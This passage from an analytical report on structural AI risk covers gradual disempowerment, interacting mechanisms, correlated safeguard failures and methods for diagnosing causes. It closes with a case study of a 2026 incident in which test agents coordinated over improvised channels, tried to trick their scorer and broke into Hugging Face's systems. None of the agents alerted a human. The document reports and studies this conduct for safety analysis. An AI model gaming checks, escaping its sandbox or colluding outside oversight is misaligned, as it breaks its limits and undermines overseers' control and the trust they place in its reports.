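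AI assistants that represent people may fail to protect their influence because an institution's AI is likely to serve the institution. A tax office would want software that collects taxes, whatever the taxpayers' own assistants advised. Accurate warnings may also fail, as decades of them about climate change have not produced enough action. But the handling of nuclear weapons suggests that leaders can show restraint when they expect to die otherwise. Their response to AI therefore depends largely on how the danger appears to them. Relative disempowerment, with incomes still rising, would look more like climate change. If an honest AI told leaders that they and their families would not survive, they would have a much stronger motive to cooperate.

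### Would people let it happen?

A slow process should leave more time to react than a sudden takeover, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether society could deal with the problems as they emerge. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process would also weaken people's means of reacting. A strike has little force when AI can do the strikers' jobs, and a protest is less likely to succeed against a government that can predict and disperse it. People would have to act while strikes and protests still worked, which may be before most people felt any harm.

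Jedlička objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Kasirzadeh compares society to a frog that stays in slowly heating water until it boils, but real frogs tend to jump out. People also respond to what they expect, not only to what has happened. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and the expectation of powerful AI could likewise set off mass movements and political conflict before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls this kind of upheaval a "social singularity".

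The criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, protests and regulation and explain why each might fail. But they don't estimate how strong the opposition would be, which is necessary for forecasting human defeat. Opposition would not guarantee a good outcome either. In Critch and Russell's story, people eventually turn against the production web, and one possible result is a war with it.

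### Has automation done this before?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may replace human thought in general, whereas earlier machines replaced particular tasks. Machines took over weaving, washing and arithmetic without disempowering humanity. People moved into other work, and most of their descendants became richer. A calculator did the sum, but somebody still had to know which sum to do. If AI can do both, there may be no other work to move into.

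This reply holds only if AI becomes better or cheaper than people at nearly everything. If some essential work still required humans, that work might become scarce and well paid. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse shortly before it is complete. Rising wages would therefore fit both their thesis and the view that automation will again turn out well.

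### What would show that it was happening?

Much of the theory is also hard to test. Relative disempowerment can happen during fast economic growth, so prosperity is only weak evidence against it. The absence of a disaster is weak evidence too, because Christiano expects no clear moment of failure. A commenter on the *Gradual Disempowerment* forum post reasonably asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims.

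Long before AI can do everything, researchers could test the theory's claim that institutions that need people less also serve them less well. They could look for towns or industries where AI has taken over most of the work, and see whether the residents or former workers lose influence over taxes, services and local politics. If these people kept their influence for many years, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

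Kulveit and colleagues also propose indicators to track. The figures for the economy are the baselines in their paper.

| Indicator | Can one measure it now? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of US output | Yes | About 60 per cent for over a century |
| US consumer spending | Yes | Fairly stable at about 70 per cent of output |
| AI's share of output, apart from labour and capital | Not without new accounting rules | No baseline |
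| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Only if companies disclose them | No baseline |
| Popular content made mainly by AI | Partly, since its origin is often unclear | No baseline |
| Close relationships between people and AI | Partly, from user numbers and surveys | Tens of millions of people use companion apps |
| Complexity of legislation | Roughly, from its length and wording | Little by itself, since laws were complex before AI |
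| AI in courts, policymaking and security forces | Partly, though much of it is secret | No baseline |

The two long economic series showed no sign of disempowerment when the paper appeared in January 2025, but AI was then doing only a small part of the economy's work. The series may also be unreliable measures of disempowerment, because labour's share could fall as profits went to human shareholders, and consumer spending could hold steady while AI systems chose more of what people bought. The companion-app figure, from the *International AI Safety Report*, measures the apps' popularity, not their influence on users.

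The indicators closest to the theory concern who makes decisions, and they have the least data. A company could collect some by recording how often its managers overrule an AI system's recommendations. It could also switch the system off for a week each year to see whether the staff can still do the work.

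## How do the mechanisms set off and strengthen one another?

Races, selection, organisational failures, interactions between systems and the gradual loss of human skill can set one another off or make one another worse, which affects both how large the risk is and what would reduce it. For example, if a company's staff can no longer work without AI, an AI fault that would once have stopped work for an afternoon may stop it for a month. The loss of skill does not cause the fault, but it makes the consequences much worse.

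### Four ways to be connected

| Relation | What happens | Example | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | One mechanism starts another | A company cuts security to keep up with a rival, and a thief copies its model | A protected security budget |
| **Amplification** | One mechanism makes another more harmful | An arms race puts AI in control of weapons, so a loss of control kills more people | Limits on what the weapons can do alone |
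| **Common cause** | One condition weakens several safeguards | A launch date shortens both the testing and the security review | A later date, or a safeguard that the date can't affect |
| **Feedback loop** | Two mechanisms strengthen each other | Hurry at one company makes its rival hurry, and the reverse | Slowing either company |

The trigger in the table comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who imagine a race in which a company spends less on information security, one of its models leaks, and someone with malicious intent obtains it. Like the invented case of the stolen model, this scenario involves three of their four categories. Thieves can also steal models from a company that has no rivals, so ending the race would not end the thefts.

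Their example of a loop starts with a race combined with a weak safety culture. Hurried researchers mistake general gains in capability for gains in safety. More capable models then arrive sooner, rivals speed up in response, and everyone has less time to learn how to control those models.

A feedback loop does not always escalate without limit. Suppose one developer cuts a week of testing, its rival responds by cutting half a week, the first developer cuts another quarter of a week, and so on. The cuts add up to two weeks. If each response is nine-tenths of the one before, they add up to ten weeks, and if each is as large as the last, they continue until no testing is left. So the size of the response matters more than the existence of a loop. Some responses work in the opposite direction, as when OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*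 (2026) therefore holds that analysts must establish the direction and strength of feedback separately for each system.

### Kilian's three categories

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) sorts structural risks by where they begin. In one category, antecedent structural causes, they begin with social conditions. For example, software developers have a strong custom of publishing their work. If they publish a powerful model in full, anyone can train away its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

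In his second category, antecedent AI system causes, the technology comes first and changes society. His main example is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. By feeding users more extreme material, they may leave voters without a shared set of facts, which makes later manipulation easier. His evidence is fairly weak, since he reports that these effects are "widely believed" and the algorithms were only one influence on the elections he mentions.

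These two categories follow Zwetsloot and Dafoe's point that AI both shapes its surroundings and is shaped by them. Kilian adds a third, deleterious feedback loops, because he thinks loops can turn manageable problems into lasting ones. In one of his examples, companies hurry to stay ahead of competitors while governments, worried about national security, invest more in AI, which intensifies the competition. In another, mistrust between the United States and China led to American restrictions on advanced chips. The restrictions created a black market and sped up China's own chip-making, which could easily deepen the mistrust.

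Kilian concedes that the scheme has "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem". He lists a race under structural causes when it leads a company to release an untested model, but also uses a race as his leading example of a loop. The categories therefore describe a mechanism's role in a particular scenario, and the same race can have both roles. This makes the categories useful for deciding where to intervene but unsuitable for counting risks.

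### When safeguards fail together

Suppose a developer has three safeguards: a test before release, a filter on dangerous requests, and a team that watches for misuse. Each fails in 10 per cent of dangerous cases, and harm occurs only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, harm occurs in 0.1 per cent of those cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose the developer is under heavy competitive pressure half of the time. Under that pressure, it rushes the test, tunes the filter badly and leaves the team short of staff, so each safeguard fails in 40 per cent of cases.

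| | Each safeguard fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Without pressure** | 10% | 0.1% |
| **Under pressure** | 40% | 6.4% |
| **True average over both** | 25% | 3.25% |
| **Estimate that assumes independence** | 25% | 1.56% |

An auditor who correctly measured the three failure rates at 25 per cent each and multiplied them would get less than half the true risk of all three happening together, because the failures cluster in the same periods. More than 98 per cent of triple failures happen under pressure.

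The clustering also changes which remedy works best. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind would lower the risk from 3.25 to 1.29 per cent. Shielding one of the existing three safeguards from the pressure, so that its failure rate stays at 10 per cent, would lower the risk to 0.85 per cent. An outside institute that tests models on its own timetable might provide such a shield. Removing the pressure altogether would bring the risk back to 0.1 per cent.

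Safety engineers have a formula for a more drastic common cause, one that defeats every barrier at once. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, considers two barriers that fail independently with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂ unless a common cause, with probability *q*cc, disables both. The chance that both fail is then

*q*cc + (1 − *q*cc)*q*₁*q*₂

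If each of two barriers fails by itself one time in 100, and a common cause disables both one time in 1,000, both fail about 11 times in 10,000, compared with once in 10,000 without the common cause. A rare shared weakness can therefore account for nearly all of the risk that both fail. The paper recommends barriers that differ in their technology, signals or power supply.

AI safeguards often share the same weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven methods of making models behave as intended with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the methods fit easily into how developers already train models: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including a model that pretends to share its developer's goals.

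Dung and Mai find the fewest weaknesses in two methods that carry a high "safety tax", meaning that they cost more money or reduce performance. They expect private developers to reject these methods for fear of falling behind. If so, competition weakens each safeguard and also steers developers towards safeguards that fail together. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they base their ratings on argument rather than tests. Their table also lists one of the two methods, iterated amplification, as having no weaknesses to deception and collusion, although their text says it may have them.

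There is better evidence that similar origins produce similar mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write separate versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI, using 23 models and three programming languages, and also found substantial shared failure. The result covers only one program, so it doesn't measure how often a developer's tests and filters would fail together. But it suggests caution when one model writes software, a second defends it and a third looks for faults, since all three may overlook the same faults.

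### Why the categories don't add up

Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 equally likely ways the next decade might go. A race contributes to a catastrophe in six of them, an organisational failure in five and malicious use in five. These counts add up to 16, but only eight futures are catastrophic, because four are counted under all three headings. In those four, the race led to an organisational failure, a leak that armed the attacker. Of the other four, two involve a race alone, one an organisational failure alone and one malicious use alone.

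The benefits of remedies overlap too. Ending the race would prevent six of the eight catastrophes and stopping every malicious user would prevent five, but doing both would prevent seven rather than 11. Adding up the risks from categories that cause one another therefore overstates the total risk. Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards understates it when their failures share a cause.

Harms that interact are also hard to add up. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that harms from AI could together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Suppose a cyberattack on the power grid does 10 units of harm, a wave of false news does another 10, and both at once do 35, because people no longer believe the emergency instructions. Adding the separate harms gives 20, which is too low because it leaves out the 15 units caused by the combination. Stopping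 either one would prevent 25 units, but adding those figures gives 50, which is too high because it counts the same 15 units twice.

Bales warns about this kind of double counting. He aims only to show that a catastrophe from interacting harms is plausible enough to study, and he doesn't estimate its probability. He also sets aside the possibility that AI will strengthen defences, for example against cyberattacks, so his argument cannot show which effect would be larger.

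Surveys have the same problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on how severe each risk is, who is responsible for it and who is vulnerable to it. It used the AI risk repository's domains, which list competition alongside the unsafe systems it may produce. The ratings can help rank concerns, but adding them up would count some harm twice.

### Attempts to draw and measure the links

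The simplest maps are causal loop diagrams. A plus sign on an arrow means that more of one thing leads to more of another, and a minus sign means that it leads to less. A loop with an even number of minus signs reinforces itself. In an example from Kilian, disinformation lowers trust in the news, and low trust encourages more disinformation. This loop has two minus signs, so an initial rise in disinformation leads to a further rise. His diagram contains two reinforcing loops, one about information and one about power, but it doesn't give the strength of each effect, so it cannot show whether either loop would level off or keep growing.

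Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024) uses one kind of diagram for chains of events along a timeline and another for loops. It makes sense to separate them because stopping one event can break a chain but may only delay a loop.

Other researchers ask people who know the systems. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), interviewers had developers of AI agents draw "bow-tie" diagrams, with a risk in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and countermeasures between the risk and each side. The diagrams are a useful record of what developers believe about products they have worked on, but they don't confirm that the causes developers name are the real ones.

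*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which experts estimate how a model's abilities would change each quantity in a risk scenario. They give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. They then discuss and revise their estimates. The procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence, but it can't make the experts independent. Experts who have read the same papers may make the same mistake, much like the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

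A simulation could in principle show how a large number of links behave together. Kilian proposes an agent-based model, a program in which simulated companies and states follow set rules through thousands of runs. He also proposes an index of structural risk to supply the model's starting values. It would cover how fast AI spreads, how far companies and armies build it into their work, what policies governments adopt, and how much people depend on AI. The index would combine these parts into one total, although some of them cause one another, and Kilian notes that two of its measures are quite similar.

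### When everything affects everything

The 50 sources of risk listed by Uuk and colleagues allow 2,450 possible links from one source to another, and an inventive expert could find some reason for most of them. A diagram that included them all would be compatible with any course of events, and it would not help an official with money for one programme decide which to choose. Researchers recognise this danger. Lawrence, in *Polycrisis in the Anthropocene*, complains that "loose and haphazard uses" of the idea of a polycrisis, or set of entangled crises, hinder knowledge. Kilian warns that a simulation with too many agents loses its usefulness.

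The objection rules out diagrams without numbers, but not the study of links. For each arrow, experts can estimate how much removing the cause would change the effect. If they put the yearly chance of a leak at 10 per cent with a race and 4 per cent without one, the race adds six percentage points and the arrow belongs on the map. If they say 10 and 9.9, and even their highest plausible estimates of the difference would not change anyone's decision, the arrow can be left out.

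Records of failures could replace some of the guesswork. In the three-safeguard example, each safeguard fails 25 per cent of the time overall. When one has failed, the chance that another fails in the same case rises to 34 per cent, because the first failure is evidence that the developer is under pressure. A developer could look for this pattern in its own logs, then compare only cases from equally pressured weeks. If pressure fully explains the pattern, it should disappear. If it remains, the safeguards share some other weakness, such as being built on the same model.

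An experiment would be more convincing. A developer could plant known faults in copies of a model, randomly assign half of its review teams much less time than the rest, and record which faults got past each safeguard. This would measure how much a deadline weakens each safeguard and how often the safeguards fail together. It would miss some of the stress of a real race, such as the fear of losing customers or a job. Nobody can run such an experiment on two rival states, so estimates of the feedback loops between them will have to rely on a few historical cases.

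## How can one tell which mechanism produced a given harm?

A developer can plant faults in its own models to learn how its safeguards fail, but someone investigating a real accident can observe only one course of events. To find out which mechanism was at work, the investigator has to ask what would have happened if one thing had been different. The investigator has to infer the answer from records, comparisons with similar cases and, for AI systems, sometimes from rerunning part of the event.

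### Five tests

The procedure below combines questions that researchers on races, selection, organisations and interactions have mostly asked separately, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The investigator first lists the decisions and events without which the harm would probably not have happened, then applies the five tests to each. Applying the tests only to the overall harm would hide cases in which one decision was hurried and another merely careless.

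| Test | Question | Yes supports | No supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Care** | Would more care by this actor alone have prevented the harm? | Organisational failure or one person's mistake, unless the rule test points to a race | Several causes that were each enough, or a harm that arose between actors |
| **Rule** | Would a rule binding all rivals have changed the choice, and would they have welcomed it? | A race | An externality, if the rule would have worked but been unwelcome |
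| **Substitution** | Would other people in the same position have done the same? | A structural cause | One person's mistake or malice |
| **Copying** | Did the trait spread because people or training copied its carriers more? | Selection | Deliberate choice, or a change that has nothing to do with copying |
| **Specification** | Did every component meet its specification? | Interaction failure | A defective component |

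The rule test needs both halves, because an enforced rule changes what almost any company does, including a monopolist. Comparing a rule that binds only the company's rivals with one that binds everyone also helps to separate the cases.

| Situation | If only its rivals must be careful | If everyone must be careful |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunt** | The company becomes careful too | It welcomes the rule |
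| **Prisoner's dilemma** | It still rushes | It welcomes the rule |
| **Harm that falls only on outsiders** | It still rushes | It resents the rule |

An internal document written before the accident, in which managers wished that a rival would also wait, would be good evidence that the company would have welcomed the rule.

The result of the substitution test depends on how one describes the "position". The description should include the people's incentives, deadline and information, but not their temperament. If it includes everything about them, anyone in that position would have done the same, so the test gives the same result for every harm.

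A component can also meet an incomplete specification, as the two booksellers' pricing programs did. The specification test therefore checks only whether each component does what its makers asked for, even if they should have asked for more.

Different tests will often point to different mechanisms in the same case. They work worst for gradual disempowerment, because there may be no decision that can be tied to a date and examined. For such cases, it is more useful to ask whether people who object to a change still have the means to reverse it.

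### When nobody's care would have been enough

Lawyers often begin with the "but-for" test, under which an act counts as a cause of a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. The care test is a version of this test. The but-for test gives a strange result when a harm is overdetermined, meaning it had more causes than were needed. If two fires merge and burn down a house, and either would have destroyed it alone, neither counts as a cause under the test.

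In collective-action problems, often no single participant could have prevented the harm by acting differently. Suppose a regulator will stop enforcing a safety standard once three of five developers ignore it, and all five do. Each developer can truthfully say that its own conduct made no difference, because the other four were enough to make the regulator give up.

Theories of actual causation try to explain why each developer is still a cause. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, count an act as a cause if the harm would have depended on it after permitted changes to the other facts. If two of the other developers had obeyed, one more obeying would have saved the standard, so each developer's disobedience counts as a cause.

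In *Responsibility and Blame*, Hana Chockler and Halpern (2004) measured this as a degree of responsibility, 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other facts one must change before the harm depends on the act. Here *k* is 2, so each of the five developers has a responsibility of one third. These shares add up to more than one, so a court couldn't use them to divide the damages.

A related problem arises when one cause acts before another that would have done similar harm. Suppose developer A releases a model on Monday and a gang uses it for an attack, but developer B was going to release an equally dangerous model on Friday. A's model caused the attack, yet stopping A would have delayed an attack by only four days. A government that wants to prevent attacks therefore needs a rule for both companies. A "no" on the care test doesn't excuse the actor, but it does mean that reforming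 that actor would achieve little.

These theories need a model of what depends on what. Someone has to establish, for example, that the regulator would have given up at three developers and not at five, because the formal definitions do not supply such facts.

### Mapping an accident

Safety engineers have more practical methods, such as Nancy Leveson's CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), which treats accidents as failures of control. Investigators collect the facts, draw a diagram of who controlled what, and ask why each person's actions seemed reasonable at the time. They then look for weaknesses in the whole structure, such as poor communication or budget pressure, and recommend changes.

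AcciMap, which the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen developed in the 1990s, arranges causes in levels. Government is at the top, followed by regulators, the company, its managers and staff, and the physical events. Arrows connect decisions to their effects on the levels below.

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), Rasmussen discussed the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left harbour with its bow doors open and capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. In his account, different people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable, and none of them could see how their choices would combine. He also thought that competition steadily pushes organisations towards the limits of safe operation.

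AcciMap makes it easy to include a regulator or a competitive market, but an arrow on the map may mean "forced" or only "made slightly easier". CAST explains individual decisions better, but it requires interviews and records that an outsider may not get. Neither method estimates how much the risk would have fallen without a given cause, so the five tests usefully supplement both.

### Would two investigators agree?

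Databases of AI incidents use fixed codes so that researchers can count and compare cases. For the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports, Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor (2022) designed a scheme that records a system's goal, its methods and its technical failures. They sensibly separate known causes from potential ones. But such a scheme gives little help in determining whether a rival's launch date contributed to a harm.

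The causal taxonomy of *The AI risk repository* has the same limitation. It would record the attack on Hugging Face as the act of an AI before deployment, but it would not record that staff had seen warnings.

A simple percentage can also overstate how well coders agree, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two people code 100 incidents as "organisational" or "other", and each chooses "organisational" 80 times. If they assigned the codes at random in those proportions, they would agree 68 per cent of the time on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieve. If they agree on 80 incidents, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

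There is little evidence on how far people agree about the causes of AI incidents, but research in older fields suggests caution. Nikki Olsen and Steven Shorrock (2010) studied how Australian military air traffic controllers used a well-known scheme for classifying human error. Agreement between the controllers was low, even on the broad categories, and individual controllers were inconsistent when they coded again months later. If 40 per cent of the incidents in a database are coded as having organisational causes, that figure may therefore reflect the coders' habits as much as the incidents.

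### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off, as is usual in such tests. The AI agents running on these models were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 95 per cent of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a model it sold.

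Two long accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of the three investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both organisations published copies of the investigation, which should count as one source.

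OpenAI's technical report describes a series of warnings.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| **Late May** | A team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | Testing continued |
| **27 June** | A security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents in the same kind of test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
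| **5 July** | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI shut the service down, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
| **19 July** | Another alarm, after the attack was over | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to the attack the next day |

Some claims about the attack rest on records, and others are interpretations of them.

| | Best established | Inferred |
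|---|---|---|
| **The models' aims** | Agents wanted to pass their tests, and many recognised that the attack was out of bounds | What they mainly hoped to find at Hugging Face |
| **Coordination** | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack | Why they helped one another |
| **Oversight** | Staff saw warnings, and testing continued or resumed | Why nobody stopped it for good |
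| **Competitive pressure** | A newspaper reported that executives cited a release schedule when employees raised concerns | That rivals determined the schedule, or that it affected these tests |

### What did the agents want?

Early accounts, including Fortune's in July (2026), described agents looking for the answers to a test, and OpenAI still describes them as trying to find solutions online. After reading the agents' written reasoning, Wijk and colleagues came to think instead that the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to trick it.

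The agents attacked another company partly to get around a check that OpenAI had not set up. They believed the scorer would examine how they had reached an answer and reject any they had obtained improperly.

The two accounts are more similar than they seem. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. An AI model made these classifications. Wijk and colleagues warn that they did not check them carefully and that the motives were often hard to tell apart.

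The evidence about impossible tasks is firmer. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not succeed honestly were evidently much more likely to look for another way. Looking for another way does not require a wish to harm Hugging Face, and neither account reports such a motive.

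### Why did they cooperate?

Records of the messages leave little doubt that the agents coordinated. Some assigned work to others, and a few agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never took part.

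Their willingness to help is harder to explain. OpenAI believes it grew out of training in which agents worked together through an approved tool. In some training runs, the research model had also learned to use improvised channels and had been reinforced for doing so. Wijk and colleagues heard a similar explanation from one researcher but could not investigate it because the behaviour's origins in training were outside the agreed scope.

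A few agents showed restraint, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. But the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it. The agents' written reasoning is useful evidence because many agents stated plainly that the attack was outside their task, which makes simple confusion an unlikely explanation.

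### Was it haste?

The best evidence of pressure is in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times report from September 2026. Months before the attack, two employees warned executives by email that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the employees, the executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI said it took such concerns seriously.

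This supports a claim about deadlines, but it is weaker evidence that competition caused them. The report quotes Joshua Saxe, who runs technology at a security company, as saying that OpenAI seemed to have cared more about beating competitors than about securing its systems, though he was judging from outside OpenAI. A company can also set a release date because it made a promise to customers or needs revenue.

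The link to the July tests is uncertain too. The model behind most of the attack was not due for release, so its launch date cannot have been the reason for the hurry. OpenAI might still have wanted results quickly to improve other models. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the research model contributed to products in this way.

### What the tests indicate

The care test gives the clearest answer. OpenAI could very probably have prevented the attack on its own by keeping the tests shut down after 5 July until it understood what the agents had been doing. It admits that the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board at that point, although one team had seen it in May and others had described it in June. Communication failed within the organisation, and OpenAI's admission is credible because it reflects badly on the company.

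The copying test is also partly met. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe forbidden systems became more common over the training runs behind the research model. Some of these attempts had earned rewards, which made the model more likely to repeat them. The selection was among a model's behaviours, not among companies. Without a comparison model that received no such rewards, nobody can tell how much of the rise the rewards caused.

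The scoring may also have encouraged cheating. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article, reports an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors. They found that an agent caught cheating got the same failing mark as one that admitted it could not do the task. Suppose a pass scores 1, an honest failure scores 0, and cheating succeeds with probability *p*. If getting caught also scores 0, cheating has a higher expected score than admitting failure at any *p* above zero. If getting caught scores −4, cheating has the higher expected score only when *p* is more than 4(1 − *p*), which means above 80 per cent.

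The specification test rules out a pure interaction failure because the agents broke their instructions, some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the barriers around the tests had flaws. But interaction made the failure much worse. One agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others, and Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that no single agent could have, even one running for a long time.

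The evidence on the substitution test is mixed. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also escaped from tests and attacked outside systems, which suggests a cause that the developers share. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that the problem was "in some sense" specific to OpenAI, citing poor security and sloppy training, but added that other companies were not much better. A good comparison would require knowing whether staff at the other companies would have resumed testing after the same discovery.

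No public evidence settles the rule test. An investigator would need to know who decided to resume on 7 July, what deadline they had in mind, and whether a competitor's plans had influenced it. The best-supported diagnosis is therefore an organisational failure that let a trained habit of cheating do harm, which communication between agents made worse. A race may have contributed, but the evidence for it is indirect.

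### How the remedy depends on the diagnosis

| If the main cause was | A fitting remedy | Would it have prevented the July attack? |
|---|---|---|
| **Organisational failure** | A duty to stop a test until someone has explained the alarm | Very probably, if staff had obeyed it in June or July |
| **Selection in training** | Rewards for admitting that a task is impossible, and penalties for cheating | It would have made an attack less likely |
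| **Interaction between agents** | Separate services for separate agents, so that they cannot exchange messages | It would probably have made the attack smaller |
| **A race** | The same minimum standards for every developer's internal tests | Only if competition had influenced the decision to continue |

OpenAI has adopted versions of the first three. If its new monitors raise a serious alarm and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are now expected to pause the work. In June, the default was to continue unless someone saw a reason to stop. The company says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

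A single developer cannot adopt the fourth remedy on behalf of its rivals. The rule would also have to cover models that are never released to the public. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that European rules may not apply to the research model, so even a law that binds every developer might not cover the tests that mattered here.

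The diagnosis also affects how long a remedy will last. If staff let the tests continue because they misunderstood the alarm, a clear duty to stop may be enough. If they did so because of a deadline, the next deadline will put pressure on them to ignore the new rule, and an outside inspector would help more than another internal procedure.

### Hindsight and missing records

Knowing the outcome makes earlier warnings look more obvious than they were. Baruch Fischhoff (1975) showed in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* that people who know how an episode ended judge that ending to have been more likely, and often do not notice that knowing it has affected their judgment. The advice of 27 June was an ordinary error if OpenAI's tools raised 500 harmless alarms for every serious one, but reckless if they raised five. Hindsight is less of a problem in judging the decision of 7 July, because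 staff already knew that agents had taken over an internal service.

Investigators could reduce the problem by mixing the June alarm with harmless ones, removing any mention of the outcome, and asking response teams at other companies which tests they would stop. The teams' answers would also provide evidence for the substitution test.

OpenAI has also run experiments on the models themselves. It found that a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that customers get. But OpenAI has locked away the research model that led the attack. This is a reasonable precaution, but it prevented Wijk and colleagues from questioning the model or rerunning its decisions.

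The investigators' independence also had limits. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, agreed the seven questions with them and could remove confidential information from the text. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the strongest part of the diagnosis rests on the company's account of itself. The investigators spent six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. They say they considered how their report might affect other developers' willingness to invite outsiders, but they stand by their conclusions.

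People inside a company can supply some of the missing information if they are free to speak. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, two of whom had helped to investigate the attack. OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers called this a pretext and warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues. Whoever is right, an investigator should not treat current employees' silence as evidence that nothing else went wrong.

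According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should also examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address its causes. METR expects this could take weeks or months.

### The pull of a favourite cause

Commentators quickly attributed the attack to problems they already worked on. IANS, a firm that advises security teams, diagnosed poor incident response in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). The AI critic Gary Marcus blamed corporate greed. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), he called the event "exactly the nightmare" he had been warning about for three years. Both may be partly right, since poor incident response and a hurried release schedule can occur together.

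Professional investigators also tend to find the causes they look for. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examines eight Swedish manuals for accident investigation. A manual built around barriers leads its users to find broken barriers and recommend new ones. Similarly, someone who has just read several chapters about races will be inclined to attribute a harm to a race.

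Before opening the records, investigators can guard against bias by writing down what would count against each diagnosis. Planning documents from early July that mention no competitor and no deadline might count against a race. Organisational failure might be a weaker explanation if most experienced teams, shown the same alarms but not told the outcome, would also have let the tests run. An investigator who cannot think of anything that would count against a favoured cause should let someone else test it.
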